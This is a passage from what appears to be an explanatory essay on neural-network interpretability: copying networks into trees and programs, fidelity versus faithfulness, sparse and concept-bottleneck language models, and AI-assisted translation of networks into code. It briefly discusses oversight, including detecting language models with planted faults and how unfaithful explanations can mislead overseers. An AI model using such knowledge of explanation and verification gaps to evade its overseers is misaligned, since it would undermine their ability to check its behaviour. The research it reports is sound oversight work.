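Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on four tasks. In cart-pole, the policy moves a cart to keep a pole upright. In half-cheetah, it controls a simulated running robot. Toy Pong is a simplified version of the video game Pong with a wall in place of the opponent. The scores for the first three tasks in the table are the highest possible.

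| Task | Network's score | Tree's score | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 200 | 200 | 3 |
| Toy Pong | 250 | 250 | 31 |
| Atari Pong | 21 | 21 | 769 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

Cart-pole is the only task with a comparison to a tree that did not copy a network. An older method that learns a tree policy by trial and error scored 104.3 after 200,000 attempts, but it still used a small network to estimate how good each action was. A second cart-pole experiment comes closer to testing whether a network is needed. The researchers wanted a policy that provably brings the pole back to rest, which neither the network nor its copy did. They replaced the network with a classical control method that calculates actions from the equations of motion, and trained a new tree to copy that method. The new tree had three nodes and scored 200, and they used a close approximation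 of the physics to prove that it was stable near the upright position. Engineers who know the equations of motion for cart-pole therefore don't need a network, even as something for the tree to copy.

Atari Pong is a weaker case because the network played from the images on the screen, while the tree received seven numbers, such as the position and speed of the ball. The tree made the network unnecessary for choosing moves, but something else had to extract those numbers from the images.

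A tree with 769 nodes is also probably too large for anyone to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a computer can always list the conditions behind an action in a VIPER tree, but people cannot work through a deep tree themselves. Some of that size may be avoidable, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) optimises trees directly and shows that VIPER does not find the best trade-off between size and performance.

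Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because software can check them. For five situations in Atari Pong, they calculated how far the inputs could shift before the tree changed its move. Each calculation took less than three seconds. The same check on a network took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four of the situations, and had not finished after an hour for the fifth.

In toy Pong, the check exposed a flaw in a tree with a perfect score. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The researchers added one node to the tree and then proved that the repaired tree never loses. The original network did not make this mistake, although they could not tell whether it made others. The proof does not cover the network, so an operator gets the guarantee only by switching to the repaired tree. An operator who kept the network and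 used the original tree to understand it would have been misled by the flaw.

### How closely copies match their originals

Frosst and Hinton measured how often their trees were right, but not how often the trees agreed with the networks. On letters, the networks were right 95.9% of the time and the tree 81.0%, so they must have disagreed on at least 14.9% of cases. Someone who used the tree to explain the networks would be wrong about at least one decision in seven.

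A tree might disagree with a network simply because no tree of that size can match it. Stanton and colleagues ruled out this explanation by giving the student the same architecture as its teacher, so that a perfect copy was possible. On an easy task, where the teacher was trained on only 200 handwritten digits, students trained on its answers to several hundred thousand images agreed with it on more than 99% of test images. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, agreement stayed below 80% even after the researchers added 50,000 artificial images. When the teacher was a group of five networks, the best student reached 86%. Fidelity was also low on larger photographs and film reviews.

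The main cause was that training got stuck. In one experiment, a student matched its teacher on only 79% of the images it was learning from, and training it for almost 17 times as long raised this to 83%. The researchers then started the student's weights part of the way from random values to the teacher's final weights. Starting a quarter of the way made little difference, but starting three-eighths of the way brought the student to nearly 100% agreement. Ordinary training had therefore failed to find a perfect solution that existed. This explanation may not carry over to trees like VIPER's, which a program builds one branch at a time, and for those trees a perfect solution also may not exist.

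Students that copied their teacher more closely did not always perform better. With a single teacher on CIFAR-100, more copying data raised the student's fidelity but lowered its accuracy, the same conflict Zhou described for rules. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between a student's agreement with its teacher and the student's performance. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found a strong correlation between fidelity and the benefit of distillation when students learned from small data sets, but even then fidelity never reached 100%. An auditor therefore cannot treat a copy's good performance as evidence that it resembles the teacher.

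High measured fidelity can be misleading, because two accurate models will often agree even if neither was trained to copy the other. If one is right 75% of the time and the other 95%, they must agree on at least 70% of cases. Stanton and colleagues therefore also tested students that had learned from a different teacher. These students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as its own students did. Much of the agreement came from all the models being good at the task, so it was weak evidence that a student had copied its particular teacher.

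A lender could run the same control. If a surrogate agrees with the lender's network on 90% of applications, and a similar model trained on repayment records alone agrees on 89%, copying the network has revealed almost nothing specific to it.

Fidelity also reveals little about inner workings. Stanton and colleagues gave some students their teacher's random starting weights. These students' internal activity became slightly more similar to the teacher's, but their agreement with the teacher stayed at 77%.

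Using a network's inner workings could make it easier to copy. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) describes an algorithm that turns a network into a decision tree faster than the best known methods can learn one from data or queries. Its guarantee depends on the strong assumption that a suitable tree exists and that simple weighted sums of the network's activations indicate which paths through the tree an input follows. Mechanistic interpretability research would need to determine whether a given trained network meets this condition.

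### Competing without a teacher

The list of three rules that predicts arrests as well as COMPAS came from a program called CORELS, which learns from past records without copying anything. The list predicts that a person will be arrested within two years in these cases:

- The person is a man aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences.
- The person has more than three previous offences.

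For everyone else it predicts no arrest. CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of:

share of past cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

The number λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If it is 0.01, a fourth rule is worth adding only if it corrects more than 1% of the cases. The program builds lists one rule at a time and abandons any beginning that cannot lead to a better list than the best one so far. When nothing is left to try, it has proved that no better list exists for those data and conditions. This search can take far too long in the worst case, but it is practical here because the lists are short and there are few possible conditions.

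COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but the information it uses beyond age, sex and previous offences did not improve on the three rules. A court can also see that the list treats young men differently from young women, and can decide whether to allow that. But COMPAS is not known to be a neural network, so the comparison shows that a black box was unnecessary, not that a neural network was. COMPAS and the list are also both wrong about one case in three. If arrests depend largely on events that no record contains, a more complicated model could not predict them much better.

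*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) returned to a 1990s project that had compared a neural network with simpler models for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The network ranked a patient who died above one who survived 86% of the time, compared with 77% for a simple linear model. The original researchers still decided that the network was too risky to use, because a set of rules learned from the same records had given patients with asthma a lower risk of death. Asthma patients had died less often, but this was because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that relied on the prediction might have sent them home.

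Caruana and colleagues tried an additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each factor:

risk score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

Each f can be any curve, so a doctor can look at a graph of how risk changes with age. The researchers also allowed a limited number of terms that combine two factors. The model scored about 0.86, slightly better than two methods that combine many decision trees. It had learned the same false pattern about asthma, but a doctor could see the asthma term and remove it. The 2015 comparison did not include a newly trained network, so it shows that the additive model did as well as the tree methods, which are strong black boxes of another kind, and about as well as the old network had.

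Additive models can also serve as copies. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) trained one to imitate COMPAS scores and another to predict actual arrests, then looked at where their curves differed. A test they devised suggested that the public data lacked at least one important factor that COMPAS uses. If so, a copy trained on those data can wrongly attribute that factor's effect to others correlated with it. Rudin suspected this mistake in ProPublica's linear imitation.

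Rudin's claim that readable models can be as accurate as unreadable ones, at least for data with meaningful columns, also rests on a more general argument. A data set usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy. Researchers call this collection the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If the set is large enough, it probably includes some simple models. This is a good reason to look for a simple model, but it does not guarantee that one exists.

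The letters experiment suggests a limit to the claim. Its data came as a table of numbers, yet the best soft tree scored 15 percentage points below the networks. Another kind of readable model might have done better. But the columns held measurements of the shapes of printed letters, which mean much less to a person than age or asthma, and the task has a clear right answer that a network can nearly always find. Where a readable model has made a network or another black box unnecessary, people had already chosen a few meaningful inputs, and the outcome was often hard for any model to predict.

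### Language models with few connections

Text and images do not come as tables whose columns have clear meanings. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that models designed to be readable were long confined to simple problems and did poorly on complicated language tasks. Recent projects try to build readability into the network itself, so they test whether readable networks can replace unreadable ones rather than whether people could do without networks altogether.

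The most thorough attempt so far is *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI published in November 2025. They trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, and they kept fewer weights as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. With so few weights, each neuron has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

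The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end quoted text. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it with every other part of the model frozen at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching mark.

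A different circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. The researchers realised that a very long list would dilute this average, and when they tried one, the full model closed a nested list with too few brackets. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary transformers of similar ability. Someone overseeing an unreadable model could therefore have learned about one of its faults by studying a readable model, even though nobody would want to use the readable model instead.

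The sparse model is impractical to use because such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary ones of the same ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to approach the efficiency of ordinary networks. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao, who led the work, calls the need to train a new model a downside but accepts it because the circuits are so clean. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still calls it difficult to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

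The OpenAI team is therefore also trying to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. It trained a sparse model alongside an existing transformer, with "bridges" that translate activity between the two. When the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other type. They call these results preliminary.

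The small circuits may not always show what the model does. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiments on simple stories and also found that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But the search could produce a circuit even when there was none to find. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the next word had to be "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 parts for a sensible task with pronouns.

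In another test, the model had to continue sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", referring to the first person. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. When both people had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, but many circuits were almost always wrong. These circuits were readable and accurate on the sentences used to find them, but they described a method the model was not using.

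Drori blames the search, not the sparse training. Drori's experiments also set the unused parts to zero, whereas the OpenAI team set them to their average activity, which Drori thinks might have given more faithful but larger circuits. Gao and colleagues had warned that their own test of faithfulness was imperfect. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) provides separate evidence that sparse training makes the weights easier to understand. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary transformers.

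### Cheaper designs that leave more unexplained

Other designs have smaller drawbacks because they make less of the network readable. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) restricts the activity that passes between parts of the model, but not the weights. At each layer, its ParityTransformer has to express its activity as a small number of features from a very large fixed set. Researchers usually look for features after training, with a separate tool, and cannot be sure that the network uses the ones they find. The ParityTransformer has to use its features because the next stage of the computation receives nothing else.

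The ParityTransformer performed about as well as an ordinary transformer at 1.3 billion parameters, but Mack and colleagues estimate that it costs 8 to 14 times as much to train. People still have to work out what each feature stands for, and the weights that turn one layer's features into the next layer's are as dense as those in any other network.

The largest of these models comes with names for many of its features. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. The team labelled over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text with more than 33,000 concepts. Just before the model produces its output, an extra layer splits its activity into three parts, so that the score of each possible next token is an exact sum:

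score = part from named concepts + part from unnamed concepts + remainder

The model learns the unnamed concepts by itself, and has about three times as many of them as named ones. After the final stage of training, the two kinds together accounted for 89% of the scores, measured by size. The other 11% is unexplained. The team tried removing it but put it back because the model became too much worse.

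In experiments with smaller models, adding the concept layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. The finished model, Steerling-8B, averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests, while six ordinary models of similar size, released between 2023 and early 2025, scored between 48.2% and 67.3%. Most of those six used far more computing power, so readability may explain only part of the gap. After training to follow instructions, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on a different set of tests, against an average of 45% for five ordinary models. Current models are much stronger than any of these.

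No readable language model has made ordinary networks unnecessary. Steerling-8B comes closest in ability, but its concept layer contains only about 4% of its parameters and explains only the last step of its computation. If the model gave someone bad medical advice, an overseer could see which concepts had raised the score of each word and turn one of them down. To find out why the model had activated that concept, the overseer would have to investigate the other 96% of the parameters, which form an ordinary transformer.

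## Small networks translated into complete programs

Researchers have come closest to a full explanation with small networks that perform one precisely defined task. In several cases, people or software have turned the whole network into a few lines of code that could replace it. The best-known case is a transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

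### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and output the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 30, the answer is 17, since 130 is 17 more than 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

Neel Nanda worked out from the weights that the network turns numbers into rotations. On a clock with 113 marks, moving the hand forward by 100 marks and then by 30 takes it past the top and leaves it at mark 17, so the clock produces the remainder automatically. The network uses five such clocks. On the first, each unit moves the hand by 14 marks, and on the others by 35, 41, 42 and 52 marks. If k is the number of marks, each unit turns the hand through an angle w = 2πk/113. For inputs a and b, the network does the following:

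1. On each clock, it looks up cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), which give the positions of the hand for a and for b.
2. Its attention heads and neurons combine these into the position for the sum, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, its output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
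4. It adds up the results from the five clocks and outputs the c with the highest total.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero, so the right answer scores 1 on every clock. A single clock would barely separate it from some wrong answers. On the clock with k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 lands 8 × 14 = 112 marks away, one short of a full turn, and scores 0.998. If all five clocks count equally, the right answer gets a total of 5 and this wrong one gets about 1.4.

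The researchers tested this account by replacing parts of the network with it and measuring the loss, which is higher when the network assigns a lower probability to the right answer.

| Change to the network | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas for a single clock | 3% higher |
| Keep only the five clocks' contributions to the output scores | 70% lower |
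| Remove the five clocks' sines and cosines from the neurons' activity | worse than random guessing |

The first change did not affect accuracy. The second deleted nearly everything the account does not explain, and the network performed better, so the unexplained part was mostly noise in this case.

A programmer can replace the whole network with one line:

answer = (a + b) mod 113

The researchers already knew this line of code because they had used it to define the task. It has near-perfect fidelity to the network's outputs but isn't faithful to how the network computes them, since it contains no clocks. Including the clocks would make the program a better description of the network but a worse way to add.

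Understanding the clocks did help the researchers explain how the network learned. For about the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised its examples. Over the next 8,000 passes the clocks gradually formed, but performance on new pairs stayed poor. It then improved suddenly as training removed the memorised answers. Someone who knew about the clocks could have watched the ability develop thousands of passes before it showed up in tests. But the researchers could measure this only because they had already studied the finished network and knew which five clocks to look for. They still had no general way to predict when such sudden improvements would happen.

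### Comparing steps as well as answers

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2025), Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues argue that a program should match a network at every stage. They compare each step of the program with the corresponding part of the network, and swap the step into the network to see whether the final answer changes. They then repeat both tests with all the steps up to that point, because small errors in separate steps can add up. Nanda and colleagues had tested the steps only one at a time.

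The clock account passed the new tests without a mismatch, but only under a generous definition of a match, which treated two intermediate results as equal if they had the same effect on everything that followed. When the researchers instead rounded the results of the second step to one decimal place and compared the numbers, the account failed completely. The account therefore captures what matters for the answer, but not everything the neurons compute.

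Palumbo and colleagues also translated a network whose method they had to discover. It decides whether five yes-or-no variables can be set so that ten conditions all hold, and it was right 99.76% of the time. Each condition has the form "x is true or y is false". They found that the network's first layer reads the conditions, and that 34 neurons in its second layer respond when particular settings of the variables satisfy all ten. If any of these neurons is strongly active, the network answers yes. Five variables have only 32 possible settings, so the network can in effect try them all.

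This program has two versions. The simpler one treats a neuron as active if any setting on its list satisfies the formula. The other uses a decision tree for each neuron, because a setting that satisfies the formula sometimes makes a neuron less active.

| | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Disagrees with the network's final answer | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Disagrees about which of the 34 neurons are active | 31% | 18% |

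The figures are upper limits at 95% confidence. The simple version has higher fidelity but is less faithful, so an analyst who compared only final answers would choose it and be wrong about the neurons on nearly a third of formulas.

A programmer would want neither version, because computer scientists have long had fast methods for this problem. Trying every setting works for five variables, but fifty variables have about a quadrillion settings. Here too, extraction explained how the network worked but did not provide a better way to do the task.

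### Automatic translation into Python

Nanda's analysis took a great deal of manual work. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built a system called MIPS that translates recurrent networks into Python automatically. Such a network updates its state each time it reads an item of input. MIPS works as follows:

1. It searches for the smallest network that can learn the task perfectly.
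2. It rewrites the weights in a simpler form that leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.
3. It looks for a pattern in the states. If they form a few tight clusters, it treats each cluster as a combination of bits (zeros and ones), and if they form a regular grid, it treats them as whole numbers.
4. It lists how each state and input lead to the next state and the output, and searches for the shortest formulas that fit the list.
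5. It puts the formulas into a Python loop.

One network learned to add binary numbers. Its states formed four clusters, which MIPS read as two bits, one for the current digit of the answer and one for the carry. The resulting program adds the way children learn to at school, from right to left:

new digit = 1 if an odd number of (first digit, second digit, carry) are 1, otherwise 0

new carry = 1 if at least two of them are 1, otherwise 0

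Nobody had given MIPS this method, although engineers have long built it into computer chips.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, meaning it produced a program that was right every time. The language model GPT-4 Turbo, given examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30 but failed on 13 that MIPS solved. Language models have improved a lot since then. Even in 2024, Michaud and colleagues wrote that their tasks could not show that MIPS was better than a language model, only that it could solve some tasks that a language model could not. They had also discarded every task their networks could not learn perfectly, so the success rate of about half applies only to networks that make no detectable mistakes.

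The failures included tasks a programmer could code in a line or two, such as finding the largest number so far or deciding whether a number is even. In some networks, the states were too noisy to form a clean grid, and a few wrong entries in the list were enough to make the search for a formula fail. Other networks, including those that had to find the most frequent number, stored information in continuous quantities that MIPS could not express as bits or whole numbers.

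Even a correct Python program can be hard to read. For a network that adds up its last five inputs, MIPS without its simplification step produced a program with a confusing series of additions and subtractions and five variables, three of which started at 198, −11 and 483. With the step, it produced an equivalent program that a reader can understand at a glance, because it stores the last five numbers and adds them.

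### Extracting a program, proving it safe and discarding the network

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who worked on MIPS, had already proposed a use for such translations. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want AI developers to treat neural networks as a way of discovering algorithms, and generally not to deploy them. Their plan has four parts:

1. Train a network until it has learned a useful algorithm.
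2. Write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do or must never do. People should keep control of this part, with help from AI.
3. Have an AI system turn the algorithm into ordinary code, together with a mathematical proof that the code meets the specification.
4. Build hardware that checks the proof and refuses to run any code without one.

One of Rudin's arguments against explaining black boxes was that a perfect explanation would replace the network. Tegmark and Omohundro make that replacement their goal because they think the inner workings of language models are too messy to verify. Unlike Rudin, they don't need the program to be readable. Checking a proof that the program meets its specification is mechanical and takes little compute, so people could rely on a valid proof even if they distrusted the AI that wrote it. They would only have to understand the specification.

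The binary adder is a small example of the whole plan. Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a language for verifying software, to prove that the extracted program correctly adds any two binary numbers, including numbers far longer than any they had tested. They had to do the proof by hand. Compact proofs instead give guarantees about the network itself, which stays in use.

In 2023, proving properties of large programs took enormous effort. AI has since greatly reduced that effort, but the plan also depends on first extracting the code from a network.

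The other difficulty is specifying exactly what the program should do. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with requirements that are easy to state exactly, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They set aside harder ones, such as "don't drive humanity extinct". Many everyday tasks also have no exact specification. A program that reads handwriting should recognise a 3, but the only definition of a handwritten 3 is that people would read it as one. One could prove that such a program never crashes, but not that it reads correctly.

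### Transformers rewritten as programs

MIPS handled only recurrent networks, whereas language models are transformers. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translated small transformers into a version of RASP, a language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed to describe what transformers compute. Its operations correspond to a transformer's parts. One selects which earlier positions in a text to draw on, another averages the information there, a third transforms the result at each position, and the last turns it into scores for the possible next symbols.

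The method first rewrites the entire transformer as a program, with a separate variable for every path that information can take through the layers. The rewriting is exact if the network works equally well after a fixed linear formula replaces its layer normalisation, a step that rescales the network's activity. But the program can be very long. It had 16,201,616 lines for a transformer with four layers and four attention heads per layer, trained to find the most frequent letter in a string.

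The method then deletes every line it can without changing the network's predictions much, and replaces learned tables of numbers with standard operations where possible. This reduced the 16 million lines to three. The short program counts how often each letter has appeared and outputs the most frequent one. The program for a one-layer network on the same task started at 56 lines and ended as an equivalent three-line program.

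Another network copied strings in which no symbol occurs twice. Its program records which symbol comes before each position, finds the position that follows the symbol it has just written, and writes the symbol at that position. The program makes clear why it only works on strings without repeats. If "a" occurs twice, followed once by "b" and once by "c", the program has no way to choose which one to write after "a".

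Huang and colleagues trained the networks on strings of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. They counted a translation as successful if the program made the same predictions as the network, at every scored position, on at least 90% of test strings. Success depended heavily on whether the network still worked on the longer strings.

| Type of task | Tasks where the network worked on longer strings | Translated | Tasks where it did not | Translated |
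|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Recognising simple formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

In the five failures among networks that did work on longer strings, layer normalisation was doing something that no fixed linear formula could reproduce.

The pattern supports part of Lucius Bushnaq's argument that networks which generalise have found something simple. It is discouraging for oversight, because the method failed on networks that break down on unfamiliar inputs, which are the ones an overseer most needs to understand. The researchers took six networks that were nearly perfect on short strings but poor on long ones, and tried to translate them into programs that matched their behaviour on short strings only. This worked for three of them, but the programs did not match the networks on long strings, so they could not explain why the networks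 failed there.

Rudin's example also has a 90% match, and the same doubt about the remaining 10% applies here. A 90% match is enough to suggest a network's main algorithm, but not to predict the network's rare mistakes.

Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program like this, because it has to store grammar and facts about the world as well as algorithms. But they find it plausible that language models contain small programs for particular jobs. Researchers have found attention heads in real language models that copy text much as the program above does.

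### A network that began as a program

In November 2026, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in Britain reported a perfect match between a game-playing network and a Python program. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026) follows up a discovery at MIT that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra could write the weights of a small network. Astra writes them in a single reply, without training the network or running any code. One of these networks plays a miniature version of Breakout, a video game in which the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks.

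The researchers gave the Breakout network's weights and the rules of the game to Astra and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and asked each to translate the network into Python. They let the two models analyse the weights with software but told them not to run the network. Astra finished in about four minutes and Opus in about six. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the researchers tested.

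The models' explanations of how the network works also agreed. Two neurons track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The next layer moves the paddle towards that column. The network ignores the bricks.

The translation was so clean because Astra had designed the network by deciding what each neuron should do and then choosing weights to make it happen. The description Astra gave at the time matches what the two models later found. Only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights are nonzero, and many of these are so large that neurons switch fully on or off. A network trained on the game uses nearly all of its weights, and most of them are small. The experiment therefore shows that AI can recover a program that another AI put into a network, but it does not show whether a trained network contains such a program.

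The models also translated three weaker AI-written networks, including one that scored 1 point at Breakout, compared with Astra's score of about 500. The programs matched those networks in every state tested, including the states where the networks made mistakes. This is an advance on Towell and Shavlik's DNA rules, which left out most of their network's errors. An overseer could use such a program to find exactly when the network would lose the ball.

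However, playing Breakout well didn't require the network. When the researchers asked language models for a Python program instead of weights, the program always scored higher. Astra's networks scored only half to two-thirds as high as its programs.

The researchers also asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, a task that people cannot easily reduce to rules. Astra designed detectors for strokes, loops and bars, and compared their output with several imagined versions of each digit.

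| Method | Accuracy on 10,000 test images |
|---|---|
| Networks written by Astra, average of three | 49.6% |
| Comparing each image with the average image of each digit | 82.0% |
| A network of the same design trained on 60,000 images | 96.7% |

Astra's networks recognised most 0s and 1s but only about a fifth of 9s. Training evidently extracts something from the images that a very capable language model cannot write down from general knowledge. However, Astra had no access to the images, which even the simple averaging method had. The decision tree that Frosst and Hinton trained directly on digit images came close to the trained network's accuracy. The gap between Astra's networks and the trained one is therefore stronger evidence that the data were essential than that the result has to be a neural network.

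Astra also did much worse at explaining trained networks. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that the MIT team had not used, and asked Astra to describe each game from the weights alone. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, Astra identified the nine holes and that some of them held something dangerous. But its description had the player catching a mole by stepping on it, when the player has to stand there and choose the "do nothing" action. In another game, it missed that a spaceship fires the objects the player has to dodge. Most of what it got right came from the first layer of weights, where a simple heat map also shows people which squares of the board matter.

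Astra had no software for this test, which may explain some of the difference from the Breakout translation. Similarly, in tests on language models with planted faults, it could often pick out the faulty model but not describe the fault. Astra was weakest on what a network does in response to an object, which an overseer would usually care about more than where the object appears.

### Several explanations for one network

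So far it has seemed natural to speak of the program inside a network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether there is only one. They trained tiny networks to compute logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A person can write XOR in several ways, for example:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

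Both formulas always give the same answer but reach it through different intermediate steps. The researchers wanted to know whether the usual tests in mechanistic interpretability would identify one set of steps as the one the network uses.

"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" starts with a network that has two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to check every possible circuit. It tests each circuit by removing the rest of the network, and finds 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly. It then looks for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logical operation consistent with the neuron's activity, and finds an average of about 536 readings per circuit, more than 45,000 in total.

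Starting from the algorithm did not solve the problem. The researchers took two algorithms for computing XOR and looked for places in the network that might store each one's intermediate values. They tested each candidate by changing the values there and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 for the method that starts from circuits, and from 8 to about 3,700 for the method that starts from algorithms. Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number, probably because the network had less spare capacity. Selecting for simplicity did not narrow the explanations to one.

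These networks are extreme cases because XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so very different explanations can easily agree on all of them. A task with more varied inputs should rule out many more explanations. But the problem persisted in a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' behaviour. Palumbo and colleagues' stage-by-stage comparisons would rule out some explanations that these tests accept, though the clock account shows that the result can depend on how closely the analyst compares the values.

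Networks trained for the same task can also work differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that changing the training settings can lead a network to learn a different mechanism for clock-face addition. The one-line program fits any network that adds correctly, so it doesn't show which mechanism a network uses.

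Huang and colleagues found more agreement when they trained ten transformers on each task, changing only the random starting weights. On the most-frequent-letter task, the ten networks had seven different circuits after pruning, but all ten translated into the same program. Some of the variety disappears because a program doesn't specify which attention head performs each step. On the task of copying a string backwards, the nine networks they could translate still gave four different programs.

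Any extracted program with the right outputs can replace a network, but which program is extracted matters a great deal to someone who wants to repair the network. In one explanation of the loan network, the use of home district might depend on a single neuron, and in another it might depend on a different part of the network. An engineer who relied on the wrong explanation could disable that neuron and leave the bias in place.

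Méloux and colleagues suggest that people could drop the demand for a single true explanation and instead ask whether an explanation predicts the network's behaviour and lets them control it. They point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. An overseer can similarly rely on claims that do not depend on which program is right. For example, anyone can check that the Breakout network ignores the bricks by rearranging them and seeing whether the paddle moves differently.

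## Language models with parts replaced by their explanations

Nobody has turned a whole trained language model into a readable program, but researchers can check an explanation of one part by replacing that part with the explanation. If the explanation captures what the part does, the model should behave as before.

### What counts as passing

The strictest measure is fidelity, or how often the model still gives the same answer. Palumbo and colleagues accept an explanation, at an error rate of ε, if:

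Prob[ answer after the replacement = original answer ] ≥ 1 − ε

They estimate ε from a sample of inputs and give a confidence interval for it.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so researchers also measure how much a replacement changes those probabilities. One common measure is perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 7 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Perplexity grows exponentially with the loss.

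Another measure, which *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) uses, is called loss recovered. In its usual form, it compares the explanation with simply deleting the part:

loss recovered = (loss after deletion − loss with the explanation) / (loss after deletion − original loss)

Suppose that a model has a loss of 2.0, that deleting one part raises it to 10, and that replacing the part with its explanation raises it only to 2.4. The explanation then recovers 7.6 / 8 = 95% of the loss added by deletion. But perplexity still rises from 7.4 to 11.0, so the model has become much worse at predicting text. The score is high only because deleting the part nearly destroys the model. If deleting a part hardly changes the model's behaviour, almost any explanation will pass, including an empty one. A test result therefore means little unless researchers also report the effect of deletion.

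Good explanations of single parts may also fail when researchers use them together. For example, if 100 explanations are each wrong on 1% of inputs, and no two are wrong on the same input, then for every input, one of the explanations is wrong.

### Programs for attention heads

Python programs are the easiest replacements to read. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write one for every attention head in the transformers BERT, GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B. The last three are decoder models, which produce text from left to right, so their heads can use only the current token and earlier ones. BERT fills in missing words, and its heads can also use later tokens.

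For a text of 20 tokens, an attention head produces a table with 20 rows. Each row shows how one token divides its attention among the tokens it can access, and adds up to 1. The program has to produce the same table from the text alone. Hayes and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They ran each model on simple children's stories and recorded the tables.
2. They gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of a head's largest weights and asked for a Python function that would reproduce them.
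3. They scored the function, showed Claude its best and worst cases, and asked for one revision.
4. For each head, they searched the programs written for all the heads and chose the one that fitted best.

The four models have 1,664 heads between them, and producing the programs cost about $150. The score is the overlap between the two tables:

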